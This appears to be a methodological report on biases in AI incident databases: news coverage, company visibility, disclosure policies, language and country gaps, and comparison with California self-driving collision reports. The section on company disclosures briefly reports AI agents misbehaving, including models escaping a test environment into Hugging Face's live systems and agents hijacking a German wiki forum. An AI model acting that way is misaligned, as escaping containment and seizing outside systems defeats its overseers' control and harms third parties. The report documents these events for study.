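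Using each theme's share of recorded incidents corrects for overall growth in news coverage of AI harm. If newspapers become twice as likely to report every kind of AI harm, all the counts double but the shares stay the same. A theme's share can still rise because reporters shifted their attention to it from another theme, as they do when an issue becomes current.

Because the 14 shares add up to 100%, a theme's share can fall even as its number of recorded incidents rises. Suppose AIM records 300 incidents in one year, 60 of them about privacy, and 450 the next year, 72 of them about privacy. The privacy share falls from 20% to 16%, while the number of recorded privacy incidents rises by a fifth. The OECD therefore describes themes with falling shares as receiving comparatively less coverage. A falling share doesn't show that a problem is being solved. Intermittent themes are also hard to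 interpret. Fake videos of politicians may become more common around elections, but political reporters also look hardest for them then.

The OECD also calculates incidents as a share of all AI news, and it reports on AIM's front page that this share has fallen. In a talk at the AAAI conference in January, the OECD (2026) described the same kind of ratio as stable while the number of reported incidents rose. The two statements may refer to different periods. In both, reported incidents have not grown faster than AI news as a whole, which is evidence against the claim that the press has become fixated on AI disasters.

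The ratio is less useful for measuring harm. Say stories about incidents grow by 50% while AI news doubles. The share is then 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 of what it was, so it has fallen by a quarter. Now consider what may have happened to the harm itself:

- If the chance that a harmful event gets reported stayed the same, harm rose by 50%.
- If that chance rose by half, harm didn't change.
- If it doubled, in step with AI news, harm fell by a quarter.

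The share tracks total harm only if a harmful event's chance of being recorded grows exactly as fast as the volume of AI news. A newspaper that hires more technology reporters will probably find more harms, but an extra article on a company's quarterly results doesn't help anyone discover a wrongful arrest. Inferring anything about harm from the share therefore requires independent evidence of how the chance of reporting changed.

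The ratio also does not measure how much attention incidents get. The OECD counts each event once, however many articles cover it, so a product launch covered by a thousand newspapers counts the same as a local fraud covered by one. If the press published ten times as many articles about every incident, the number of recorded incidents would grow only to the extent that the extra coverage revealed new events, and the ratio might hardly change.

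### What different countries and outlets cover

The mix of harms in the news also depends on who publishes it. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected English-language online articles from six countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024. Their search produced 178,172 links to established news sites, but they could download only 31,252 of the articles because of paywalls and missing pages. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify negative effects of AI, which it found in 12,385 of these articles, and to sort the effects into seven risk categories. The model did well on a sample that people had also sorted, though it was weakest on the category for harmful relationships with AI and over-reliance on it.

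The percentages below are shares of each country's articles. One article can fall into several categories.

| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
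| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

Allaham and colleagues found statistically significant differences between countries in every harm category except privacy and security. Their tests treat each article as an independent observation, but articles from the same newsroom are not independent, so the differences are less certain than the tests suggest. The larger gaps, such as the one between South Africa and Israel on economic and social harm, are still hard to explain by chance.

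The causes of these differences are harder to identify. South African newspapers may write more about inequality because their editors care more about it, or because AI worsens it more there. A content analysis starts from published articles, so unlike the permit study, it can't separate these two kinds of explanation. It also counts articles about risks, including opinion pieces on jobs that may disappear, and no incident collection would accept most of these. Still, the figures show that a collection's mix of harms can shift when it takes in more news from one country and less from another.

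Within the United States, the harms that news outlets cover also vary with their political leaning. Allaham and colleagues grouped 7,893 American articles from 69 outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Malicious use appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 36.2% of those from left-wing outlets. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of right-wing articles and 24.9% of left-wing ones. Economic, social and environmental harm appeared in 25.7% of right-wing articles, compared with 40.2% of articles from outlets just right of centre. The right-wing group has only about 460 articles, so a few outlets that published many of them could account for much of these differences.

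Right-wing and left-wing outlets also covered very different stories within the same category. Under discrimination, right-wing outlets wrote about Google's Gemini drawing America's founding fathers as people of colour and about chatbots biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and about Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police arrested her after a facial recognition error. A contributor who reads only one side's press will find plenty of discrimination to submit, but not the kind that the other side's press covers. Older research on political leaning is mixed. Allaham and colleagues cite a British study from 2018 in which right-leaning papers stressed economics and national security while left-leaning ones stressed bias and privacy, and another from 2023 that found no strong polarisation in headlines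 about ChatGPT.

Up to October 2024, the category that all six countries covered least was people's relationships with AI systems and their over-reliance on them, which appeared in 9.3% of articles. Incidents of this type rose in the AIID in 2025, according to the analysis that TIME published. Mengesha and colleagues describe a run of prominent stories from 2024 onwards about people who killed themselves after confiding in chatbots, followed by lawsuits. The rise in recorded incidents therefore coincided with growing news attention to a previously neglected subject. The harm may have grown as well, since chatbot use certainly did. But the change in attention alone would be expected to increase recorded cases, so we can't tell from the increase how much of it came from growth in the harm.

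### How a blog post became a study

Collections also influence the news they draw on. Allaham and colleagues chose some of their search terms from common phrases in articles the AIID had already collected, which is fairly harmless. A more consequential case began on 2 February 2026, when Atherton posted the AIID's roundup of the 108 incident IDs added since November. One heading was "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model".

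The post, an editor's commentary on a batch of records, calls impersonation for profit the largest thread in the batch. It cites 18 records of such scams, from fake Thai newsreaders promoting investments to a fake Elon Musk selling a diabetes cure. It doesn't compare that number with earlier quarters, and it notes that some incidents in the batch are old. According to the dates it lists, nine of the 18 scams happened between November and January, and the earliest happened in October 2023.

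Four days later, *The Guardian* published Aisha Down's article "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Abraham and colleagues, who include the AIID's founder, Sean McGregor, recount this as a criticism of their own side. In their view, calling an informal blog post a "study" suggests how much the public wants such pronouncements and how much care is needed in making them.

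Other outlets made stronger claims. Nawrocki (2026) wrote in *Staying on Guard Against the Growing Use of Deepfakes*, on a payments industry site, that the AIID had documented more than a hundred separate deepfake incidents in three months. But the 108 records cover all kinds of AI incidents, including a Waymo car that ran over a cat and a school security system that mistook a clarinet for a gun. Nawrocki also called investment scams the fastest-growing use of deepfakes, although Atherton had written only that impersonation for profit was the largest thread. On 9 February, TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026) again presented the post as a study, and said it showed that the problem had entered the mainstream.

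The AIID holds many deepfake scams partly because newspapers write about them a lot. The post therefore isn't evidence of how fast deepfake fraud is growing, though it may well be growing fast. In the next roundup, in May, Atherton wrote that such scams remain prominent in reporting and "are therefore reflected in our ingestion trends". They were the largest group in that batch, with 22 of the 109 new IDs.

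This could create a loop. Newspapers report scams, contributors submit the articles, an editor remarks on the pattern, and newspapers report the remark as a finding. If AI news works like protest news, the next scam is then more likely to be covered, and so to enter the database, because it belongs to a running story. Nobody has measured whether the February coverage had this effect. The 22 scams can't show whether it did, because many came from Atherton's own searches of Balkan news and date from 2023 and 2024. Even without such a loop, a policy paper that cites the AIID's records and *The Guardian*'s headline as two separate signs of rising fraud counts the same evidence twice.

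## How company visibility affects which harms are recorded

Reporters and contributors pay more attention to well-known companies. If a chatbot from OpenAI and one from an obscure start-up give the same dangerous advice, the OpenAI case is more newsworthy and more likely to reach a collection. Incident counts by company therefore depend both on how much harm a company's products do and on how well known the company is.

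### Which companies appear most often

In May 2024, the AIID listed Tesla as the deployer (the organisation that put the system to use) in 39 of its 657 incidents (6%), according to Agarwal and Nene. Facebook was listed in 36, Google in 28, Amazon in 21, OpenAI in 20 and the robotaxi company Cruise in 12. Together these six companies accounted for just under a quarter of the database.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) pooled the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, removed hazards and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. To check whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI later caused, they needed companies that file reports with the US stock market regulator, the SEC. Of the 9,001 incidents, 1,901 involved a company with suitable filings before and after the event.

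Five companies account for 76% of those 1,901 incidents: Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta (which owns Facebook), Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft. Amazon has 150 incidents. About 140 other companies share the remaining 24%, an average of about three each, though Apple alone has 72.

The 76% figure makes AI harm look more concentrated than it is in the record as a whole. It corresponds to about 1,445 incidents, or 16% of all 9,001. That share couldn't exceed 20% even if the five companies were behind every incident involving an SEC-registered company that the researchers excluded for lack of filings. Most recorded incidents involve no company registered with the SEC. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) similarly matched only 307 of 1,389 AIID incidents to US-listed companies, and 21 companies accounted for all 307. Allmendinger and colleagues note that OpenAI,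 which isn't listed, has more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. TikTok, Anthropic and X come next among the unlisted companies.

Company rankings also depend on whether researchers count deployers or developers. When a lawyer submits fake court cases that ChatGPT generated, the lawyer is the deployer and OpenAI is the developer. Tesla led the 2024 ranking of deployers, but an older version of the MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* ranked developers and had OpenAI first and Meta second. They accounted for 14% and 10% of the incidents involving the ten most frequently reported developers.

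Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the collections rely on the media and so overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. They don't estimate the size of this bias.

### Why a company's count may be high

The number of OpenAI incidents in the MIT tracker rose sharply in 2023, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Millions of people had started using the product, it could fail in new ways, technology reporters were writing about it daily, and "ChatGPT" was becoming a common word for any chatbot. Each of these could have raised the count, as could a company's decision to publish its own failures.

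| Possible reason for a high count | What to expect if it is right | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| More users | Incidents per user are similar to competitors' | Monthly use of each product |
| More harmful products | The company also does worse in records that don't depend on news | Identical tests of competing products; compulsory reports |
| More reporters watching | Its recorded incidents include many minor ones, while obscure competitors' are mostly serious | Severity of incidents by company; an independent list of events |
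| A brand name used for a whole class of product | Some "ChatGPT" incidents turn out to involve other chatbots | Chat histories, screenshots and court exhibits |
| The company's own disclosures | The company is the first source for many of its incidents | The earliest report of each incident |

The effects of use and attention on incident counts are hard to separate because the two tend to grow together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, warns that public attention creates a spurious correlation between AIID incidents and the growth of AI use. Comparing incidents by severity can help separate the two effects. More users should increase both deaths and trivial mishaps, whereas more reporters should mostly increase the number of mishaps recorded, since a death would probably make the news anyway. Experts often disagree about finer grades of severity, so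 the safest test would compare deaths with all other incidents.

Misused brand names mostly come from the news reports that editors rely on. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to infer that OpenAI or another company made a system merely because its products are common. But if a newspaper calls some other chatbot "ChatGPT", the editor usually has no evidence to correct it. Some of the database's own tags are also doubtful. In August 2026, the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* page listed ChatGPT as the deployer of a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a car for a dollar. Under the current guide, the deployer would be the dealer. The page also lists incidents that harmed OpenAI, so a count of everything on it would mix those with incidents the company was responsible for.

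A large company's total can also cover very different products. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Allmendinger and colleagues count both under Alphabet. But a single fault can also produce many incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, cautions that one product may generate many of them and that the counts do not measure distinct failures.

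### Incidents per user

Dividing incidents by users is the obvious way to compare companies of different sizes. Allmendinger and colleagues don't give user numbers, but Amazon's 150 incidents are 2.1 times Apple's 72, so the two companies have the same number of incidents per user if Amazon's AI has 2.1 times as many users as Apple's. Amazon's rate is about double Apple's if they have equally many users, and about half if Amazon has four times as many.

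Real user figures would still not settle the comparison, partly because users are often the wrong thing to count. In December 2018, a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The risk of such an accident depends on how many people work beside robots, not on how many use Alexa. The number of users also changed enormously over the ten years that the incidents span.

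Even with the right unit, the ratio depends on both the harm rate and the probability that a harm is recorded. Suppose Amazon and Apple had equal exposure, and reporters were 2.1 times as likely to cover a harm involving Amazon. Coverage alone would then explain the difference in the counts. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of coverage bias. Drug regulators, who also often lack user numbers, use disproportionality ratios to check whether one kind of harm makes up an unusual share of a product's reports.

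### Companies that publish their failures

A company can raise its own count by disclosing more incidents. In September and October 2026, OpenAI published at least ten cases in which its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had misbehaved. Six appeared in September, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). Four more followed in October, including two that OpenAI rated "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). OpenAI was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

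Cases that OpenAI discloses reach the collections easily. *Fortune* and *Axios* covered its disclosures, and the AI Incident Database's guide lists company disclosures among the best sources for a new record. The database's *ai agent system developers* page includes an incident from July 2026 that OpenAI reported. During a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Editors normally leave out failures that stay inside testing, so some cases OpenAI publishes won't qualify.

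Comparing companies by their incident counts can be unfair to those that disclose more. Suppose that agents at each of two companies cause 100 harmful events and journalists uncover five at each. If one company then publishes 20 of the others, collections will hold 25 incidents for that company and five for the silent one, although their agents did equal harm. In May 2024, the AIID listed OpenAI as a deployer in 20 incidents, so ten more would have raised its count by half. OpenAI's total is now far larger, and ten more would hardly change its place in an overall ranking. But in a narrow category such as misbehaving agents, one company's disclosures could still account for much of the record.

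Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their securities filings, although the companies may have acknowledged others elsewhere.

OpenAI's list is incomplete too. In early September, Reuters revealed that the company's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). OpenAI published its six September cases about two weeks later. The press coverage may have encouraged it to do so, though the timing alone doesn't prove this. If it did, the disclosures are partly a result of the company's visibility.

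Companies can publish only what they detect. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic reflect how much each invests in detection, and that the criteria may change over time. A developer that doesn't monitor its agents will have little to publish, just as a carmaker will learn of fewer crashes if its vehicles don't transmit crash data.

Disclosure distorts trends mainly when a company changes its policy. If a company starts publishing its failures in 2026, its recorded incidents jump that year even if its products are no more dangerous, and they drop again if it stops. Harm may even fall as the count rises. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings. An analyst can check for this distortion by calculating the trend twice, once with all incidents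 and once without those that first came to light through the company responsible.

### Incidents without a named maker

Almost half of all incidents in the MIT tracker can't be attributed to any company because the system's developer is unknown. If half of the incidents in a database have no known developer, a company that appears in 7% of all incidents could be involved in anywhere from 7% to 57% of them.

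The gap is widest for deliberate misuse. A fraud victim may realise that a voice was synthetic but is unlikely to find out which program produced it. Allmendinger and colleagues classify 3,828 of their 9,001 incidents (43%) as the work of malicious users, and 1,706 of those have no named provider or deployer. As a result, such misuse makes up only 8% of the 1,901 incidents they could match to SEC filings. A ranking of companies can therefore greatly understate the harm done with a voice-cloning tool that is popular with criminals, whereas car crashes are easy to attribute because the carmaker's name is on the car.

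Worth, Snaith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Data Transparency*, tried to trace the systems in 135 AIID incidents from January 2022 to March 2024. They dropped 23 incidents because the reports didn't name a usable system or model, and also removed duplicates and other unsuitable cases. They couldn't identify the underlying model for 29 of the 54 systems that remained. Chatbots and image generators were the easiest to trace, while self-driving cars, facial recognition and recommendation systems were the hardest. The sample included only incidents whose reports mentioned data, so these proportions may not hold for the whole database. The company may also be known even when the model isn't, as with Tesla's cars.

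Suppliers often go unnamed even when the deployer is famous. The reports on the bear repellent accident don't say who made the robot, so the incident counts against Amazon alone. When Allmendinger and colleagues also included companies that had supplied a component, such as the language model inside another company's product, they added only 53 incidents to the 1,901. This may be because suppliers are rarely involved or because reporters rarely find out about them.

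Better attribution could create a false trend. If AI-generated images and recordings increasingly carry marks that identify the program used, incidents will move from "unknown" to named companies, whose counts will rise without any additional harm. Editing rules can have a similar effect. In its current guide, the AIID discourages "Unknown" tags and tells editors to use a description such as "scammers" or leave the name out. The number of "unknown" developers could therefore fall without anyone learning more about who they are.

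### How to measure the effect of visibility

No study has measured how much more likely a harm is to be recorded when the company that caused it is well known. Doing so would require a list of harmful events compiled independently of the incident collections, such as every complaint about automated hiring that a regulator received in a given year. Researchers would note each event's severity, place and date, and measure the company's visibility by counting the articles about it in the previous year, excluding those about incidents. They would then check whether each event appears in the AIID and AIM, and compare the recording rates of well-known and obscure companies whose cases were otherwise similar. Matching on severity is essential because people may be more willing to complain about a minor harm when the company is well known.

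If collections recorded 10% of cases at famous companies and 5% at obscure ones, the study would need about 435 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 2% and 1%, it would need about 2,300 in each.

When a famous company buys an obscure one, the product and its users may change little in the first few months, though the owner is now far better known. A sudden rise in recorded incidents after many such takeovers would suggest that visibility affects recording.

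The OECD could test AIM's classifier more easily. It could take articles about real incidents, replace the name of a famous company with that of an obscure one, and run both versions through the classifier. If the classifier accepted more of the originals, the difference could come only from the company's name or random variation between runs. But the test would miss any preference for famous companies in newsrooms' decisions about which incidents to cover.

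## How language and country affect which harms are recorded

Most of the people and software that compile incident collections have worked from English sources, so a harm reported only in Albanian or Amharic newspapers can go unrecorded, even if it involves a famous company. If a collection adds sources in more languages, its count will rise even when the amount of harm stays constant.

### Languages in the AIID

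Every report in the AIID was in English until August 2022, when McGregor and Varela (2022) announced in *Multilingual Incident Reporting* that the database would accept reports in 133 languages and translate them by machine. They limited the site's menus and forms to English and Spanish, partly because they had many collaborators who could correct bad translations between the two.

Even when all its sources were in English, the database included incidents from outside the English-speaking world. In Incident 36, a woman in China was publicly shamed for jaywalking after a camera system detected her face in an advertisement on the side of a bus. Foreign newspapers like to report such unusual stories, but a more ordinary mistake by the same cameras would probably have been reported only in the Chinese press. Foreign incidents in an English-language record are therefore likely to be stranger or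 more serious than domestic ones.

The new policy had little visible effect at first. Richards and colleagues, using data from March 2025, wrote that submissions still came almost exclusively from English-language media. Agarwal and Nene found that the most common sources in May 2024 were *The Guardian*, *The Verge*, *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *Wired*, *Vice*, Reuters and the BBC. These eight American and British outlets had supplied 632 reports. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) gives a total of 3,545 reports for the whole database three months later, so the eight accounted for almost a fifth.

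The editors' rules don't require an English source. Atherton and McGregor rank local reports with unique facts third among the sources on which to base a record, behind official documents and well-sourced independent reporting. The database's main shortage is of people who search the local press in other languages.

### Languages in AIM

AIM may at first have used only English-language news, although its supplier, Event Registry, collects news in many languages. *Discover the Power of newsAPI.ai* (Kappus, 2024) puts the supplier's coverage at more than 150,000 publishers in over 60 languages. When the OECD launched AIM, it mentioned more than a million stories a day. But the OECD's *Event Registry data*, which describes the method AIM used until November 2024, refers to 150,000 *English* articles a day. If both daily figures are right, AIM drew on less than 15% of the supply. One of the 150,000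 figures may be a mistake, since one source gives that number for publishers and the other for daily articles. Still, the old classifier was built on RoBERTa, a language model trained on English text, which also suggests that AIM began as an English-language collection.

In November 2024 the OECD replaced that classifier with OpenAI's GPT-4o models, which can read many languages. The OECD's description of the current method again gives the figure of 150,000 articles a day but doesn't specify a language. Some recent entries may reflect wider language coverage. For example, few English-language newspapers would cover the forged bank transfers in Naples, though an Italian agency's English service might have carried the story.

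If AIM did add languages in or after November 2024, that change alone would have made its count jump. The OECD is relabelling older entries with the new models so that the whole series follows one method. This can correct those entries, but it can't add Italian or Korean events that the old system never collected.

An outside researcher could settle this in a few days by randomly sampling AIM entries from each month of 2024 and 2025 and noting the language of the attached articles. If the share of entries without any English article jumps, the researcher can recalculate the trend using only entries that have one.

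### Where recorded incidents happen

AIAAIC records a country for each case, while the AIID had no such field in May 2024. That month, according to Agarwal and Nene, 424 of AIAAIC's 905 cases (47%) were tagged with the United States alone. Britain had 59, China 53, India 21 and Canada 18. Canada, with about 40 million people, had almost as many cases as India, with 1.4 billion.

Part of this gap may be real, because Canadians may use more AI per person than Indians do. The tag can also refer to either the place an incident came from or the place it mainly affected, so AIAAIC may count an American product that hurts people in several countries as an American case.

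AIM's country tags were once much worse. In *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence*, Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues (2024), who had helped develop AIM from Ljubljana, filtered its 12,883 incidents and hazards for Slovenia and got two results. One was about Microsoft's carbon emissions, and its only visible link to Slovenia was a remark that the company used more electricity than the country did.

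That leaves at most one Slovenian case. If AIM's entries were distributed in proportion to world population, Slovenia would have only about three, and the difference between one and three could easily be chance. For small countries, a low count is therefore weak evidence of a gap in coverage.

AIM now uses a language model to assign the country, based on articles from three outlets that rank highly in their own countries. Previously, as Ledford notes, it took each headline and summary from whichever outlet had the most web traffic, which would tend to favour large international sites. Country totals from before and after the change are comparable only if the OECD has relabelled the older entries.

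Studies that combine the collections inherit these gaps. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the October 2026 study of 1,331 incidents involving children, took 1,143 of them (86%) from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. The paper warns that all three rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory sources. It has no geographic breakdown because it didn't code the country of each incident, and it cautions against treating its figures as global. It also expects slow harms to be under-counted, and notes that every case came through an adult intermediary such as a reporter or a lawyer.

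One of the study's examples, cited to an English-language Reuters report, is from Almendralejo in Spain, where pupils used an app in 2023 to make fake nude images of their classmates. A similar case in a town that Reuters didn't cover would have been much less likely to enter the sample. The study also finds that its most common type of failure, using AI in ways that violate the norms of a setting, peaked in 2024–2025. The authors attribute this to AI spreading into unsuitable settings, but AIM changed its method in the same period, and any new languages would have added to the peak.

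### The Kosovo search

Atherton began searching the Kosovo press after he noticed reports of AI-generated media around the country's 2026 election. He read the local coverage, working backwards in time, to see what the record would look like with incidents that had received little or no attention abroad. At least 15 of the 148 incident IDs added from May to July concern Kosovo, which has about 1.6 million people.

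The table compares Kosovo with some much larger places, using the titles of the first 122 incidents in that batch. Titles don't always name a location, so a few incidents may be missing.

| Place | Approximate population | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Kosovo | 1.6 million | 15 |
| India | 1.4 billion | 7 |
| Africa | 1.5 billion | 3 |
| Latin America | 660 million | 1 |
| Japan | 120 million | 0 |

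The search works as a small natural experiment because it changed how hard somebody looked, but not what had happened in Kosovo or what its newspapers had printed. Six of the 15 incidents date from August to December 2025. Journalists had already found them, attributed them to AI and published them, yet all six had been missing from the database for at least four months, and the oldest for at least eight. Of the six filters between a harm and a record, capture was the one that had kept these cases out.

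The AIID had been accepting reports in Albanian, Kosovo's main language, since 2022. That evidently wasn't enough to bring these incidents in.

The other nine incidents are weaker evidence. They date from 30 April to 30 May 2026, so a contributor might have submitted some of them without a special search. Some may also be the reports that drew Atherton's attention to Kosovo.

It's tempting to scale the result up. Fifteen incidents among 1.6 million people would correspond to about 77,000 worldwide. That number is meaningless, for several reasons:

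- Atherton chose Kosovo because he had already seen signs of AI-generated media there. A country picked at random would probably yield less.
- Fourteen of the 15 incidents are political, and the nine recent ones fall in the weeks before a snap election on 7 June. The search says almost nothing about refused loans or faulty medical software, or about quiet years.
- The number depends on how an editor divides up a campaign. Two of the records cover fake airport videos of Kosovans returning from abroad to vote, one for clips supporting Albin Kurti, a leading politician, and the other for clips opposing him. Another editor might have made one record of both, or several of each.
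- Atherton didn't publish a list of the outlets he searched, his search terms or a rule for when to stop, so nobody can repeat the search elsewhere and compare the results.

A search of the local press in Ohio might also find many unrecorded incidents, so the effect of language can't be separated from that of being local news in the Kosovo result.

The search shows that at least six incidents that were public in Kosovo were missing from the AIID for months, and Kosovo is unlikely to be the only such country. But even Kosovo's recording probability is unknown without a count of the Kosovo incidents that the database already held.

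The AIID's intake rose from 109 IDs in February–April to 148 in May–July, an increase of 36%. Without the 15 incidents from the Kosovo search, it would have risen by 22%. The earlier quarter also included some incidents found in Balkan news, so this comparison slightly overstates the search's effect. The search also increased a group of incidents on political influence from 11 to 25. If Atherton doesn't repeat the search, Kosovo will appear to have far fewer incidents in 2027, whatever happens there.

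### Why a country may be missing

If people in a country use little AI, a nearly empty record may be accurate. Researchers can check usage through surveys of internet users or traffic to the main chatbots, though traffic data will miss people who hide their location to get around a block.

If a country has few recorded incidents for any reason other than a lack of AI, harm happened there and went unrecorded. Journalists may know about the harm but be afraid to publish, especially if the government runs the system. Censorship should affect some harms more than others. Chinese police publicised the ten fake-news cases that AIM recorded, but they are much less likely to publicise a wrongful arrest based on a police camera. If a country's newspapers report many AI scams by private criminals but no mistakes by state systems, fear is a more likely explanation than a lack of AI.

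Some countries have a free press but too few reporters to notice these harms. Scams and refused benefits are then recorded in the files of banks, ombudsmen and consumer agencies but not reported in newspapers. A collection can fix the problem by translating more only when local outlets have published the story and nobody abroad has read it.

These explanations matter for trends because the conditions behind them can change. If a government closes newspapers while installing more cameras, the number of recorded incidents can fall even as harm rises. Cheap machine translation raises the number, and could add many incidents from countries where the amount of harm has barely changed.

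### An audit of local news

A systematic version of the Kosovo search could measure how much local reporting the collections miss. Researchers would list all the news outlets in several countries, then randomly select outlets and weeks from, say, 2023 and 2026. Selecting weeks at random keeps the audit from clustering around elections. At least one country should have a local press that publishes in English, as a control. If the AIID holds 20% of the incidents reported in small American newspapers and 5% of those in small Albanian ones, the difference is due to language or country, not just local obscurity.

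Native speakers would then search the chosen outlets with a fixed list of terms. They should also read some complete issues, since a story about a wrongly refused pension may never use the words "artificial intelligence". Two people would judge each story against one written definition, such as the AIID's five questions, without knowing whether any collection already holds it. They would merge articles about the same event and give less weight to events that many outlets covered, because those are more likely to be sampled.

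Finally, the researchers would look for each event in copies of the AIID and AIM saved before the search began. They would have to wait until then to submit any incidents they found, because submitting them earlier would fill the gap they were trying to measure.

If the audit finds 100 incidents from one year and the AIID holds ten of them, the recorded share is 10%, with a margin of error from about 5% to 18%. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 10% to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 690 incidents from each year. No small country could supply that many, so they would have to pool countries or languages.

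A rise of that size would increase the count for those countries by half without any change in harm. But the audit covers only harms that a local outlet has reported. In a country where newspapers report no AI harm, it would have no stories to check, so it would find no omissions and the recorded share would be undefined.

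## Comparing news-based records with compulsory reports

Searching local newspapers can find only harms that somebody published. Compulsory records, made up of reports that the law obliges companies or others to file, can include events that no journalist heard about. The longest-running compulsory record for AI covers self-driving cars in California. Under *Reporting Collisions* in the California Code of Regulations, a company testing such cars on public roads had ten days to tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) about any collision that damaged property or hurt somebody. It also had to report its test miles every year. Abraham and colleagues' comparison of these collision reports with the AIID is the most direct test so far of whether a news-based collection can track harm over time.

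### Two records of self-driving cars

Abraham and colleagues found 75 self-driving incidents in the AIID between July 2014 and February 2025, with none in 57% of the months. They also compared the AIID's monthly counts with the DMV's from January 2019 onwards. The AIID had 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the DMV had 0 to 22 collisions.

California DMV (2026) lists about 490 collisions by date from December 2020 to November 2024, while the AIID has 39 self-driving incidents for those four years. Even if all 39 were Californian collisions, the AIID would have recorded only 8% of the collisions on the list, so 8% is a rough ceiling on the probability that it records a collision.

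For trends, it matters more whether the two counts rise and fall together. Their correlation was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Squaring that figure shows that one series can predict 1.5% of the variation in the other. News can lag behind events, so Abraham and colleagues also tried shifting the AIID series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a shift of two months, and no shift gave a statistically significant result.

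They then sorted each month of each series into one of six phases borrowed from the study of epidemics. They labeled months with no incidents "No Evidenced Occurrence" and the others according to how high the count was for that series and whether it had been rising. A rising count, for example, meant "Rapid Expansion". The two records received the same label in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa divides this difference by the largest difference possible, which gives (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

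Finally, they used an algorithm to look for breakpoints, months in which the average level of a series shifts. It found three in the AIID and five in the DMV's record. The two records shared only two breakpoints, in February 2021 and November 2024.

The DMV's record and the AIID diverged after the robotaxi company Cruise stopped operating in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the DMV's record fell to almost none, but the AIID's self-driving count was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute the increase to a burst of news coverage. It could easily be due to chance, but losing a whole fleet should have lowered the count.

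### How much the comparison proves

Small numbers explain much of the weak correlation between the AIID and DMV counts, but probably not all of it. If the AIID had recorded every collision on the DMV's list with the same 7% probability, it would be an unbiased sample, but it would contain less than one incident a month, so its monthly counts would vary mostly by chance. The DMV's list averages about nine collisions a month, with a standard deviation of about five, so the expected correlation would be only about 0.4. The observed correlation is lower still, at 0.123, with a margin of error from −0.09 to 0.33.

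The kappa has a similar problem. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the months, and Abraham and colleagues never give the DMV's record the matching label, so the two could agree only in the other 39 months (46%). In those 39 months, the labels matched 13 times, against about eight expected by chance. Abraham and colleagues also state that at least one collision was reported every month from January 2019, but the California DMV list has none for April 2020, November 2020 or December 2023.

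The breakpoints are weak evidence either way. Each falls a multiple of five months after January 2019, which suggests the algorithm tested only every fifth month. With so few candidate dates, at least two matches would occur by chance about one time in five.

The dates are also inconsistent, because January 2019 to February 2025 is 74 months but the paper gives results for 85. The DMV data may run to January 2026, which would make exactly 85. The paper mentions 793 collision reports, but the DMV lists only about 620 for July 2019 to February 2025. If the data ended in February 2025, the other 170 or so would have to come from the first half of 2019, nearly three times as many as in the second half. Including the rest of 2025 makes the numbers fit. If the analysis then treated the last 11 months as having no AIID incidents, it made the two records look less alike than they are.

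The larger difficulty is that the records count different things:

- **Place.** The AIID takes incidents from anywhere, and the DMV only from California.
- **Severity.** A scratched bumper belongs in the DMV's record, but hardly any newspaper would report it.
- **Type of event.** The 75 AIID incidents include one about the navigation app Waze during a wildfire and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver assistance. Neither is a collision.
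- **Permits.** The DMV's rule covered only cars operating under testing permits. Companies that carry paying passengers without a driver do so under deployment permits, so those trips fell outside it.

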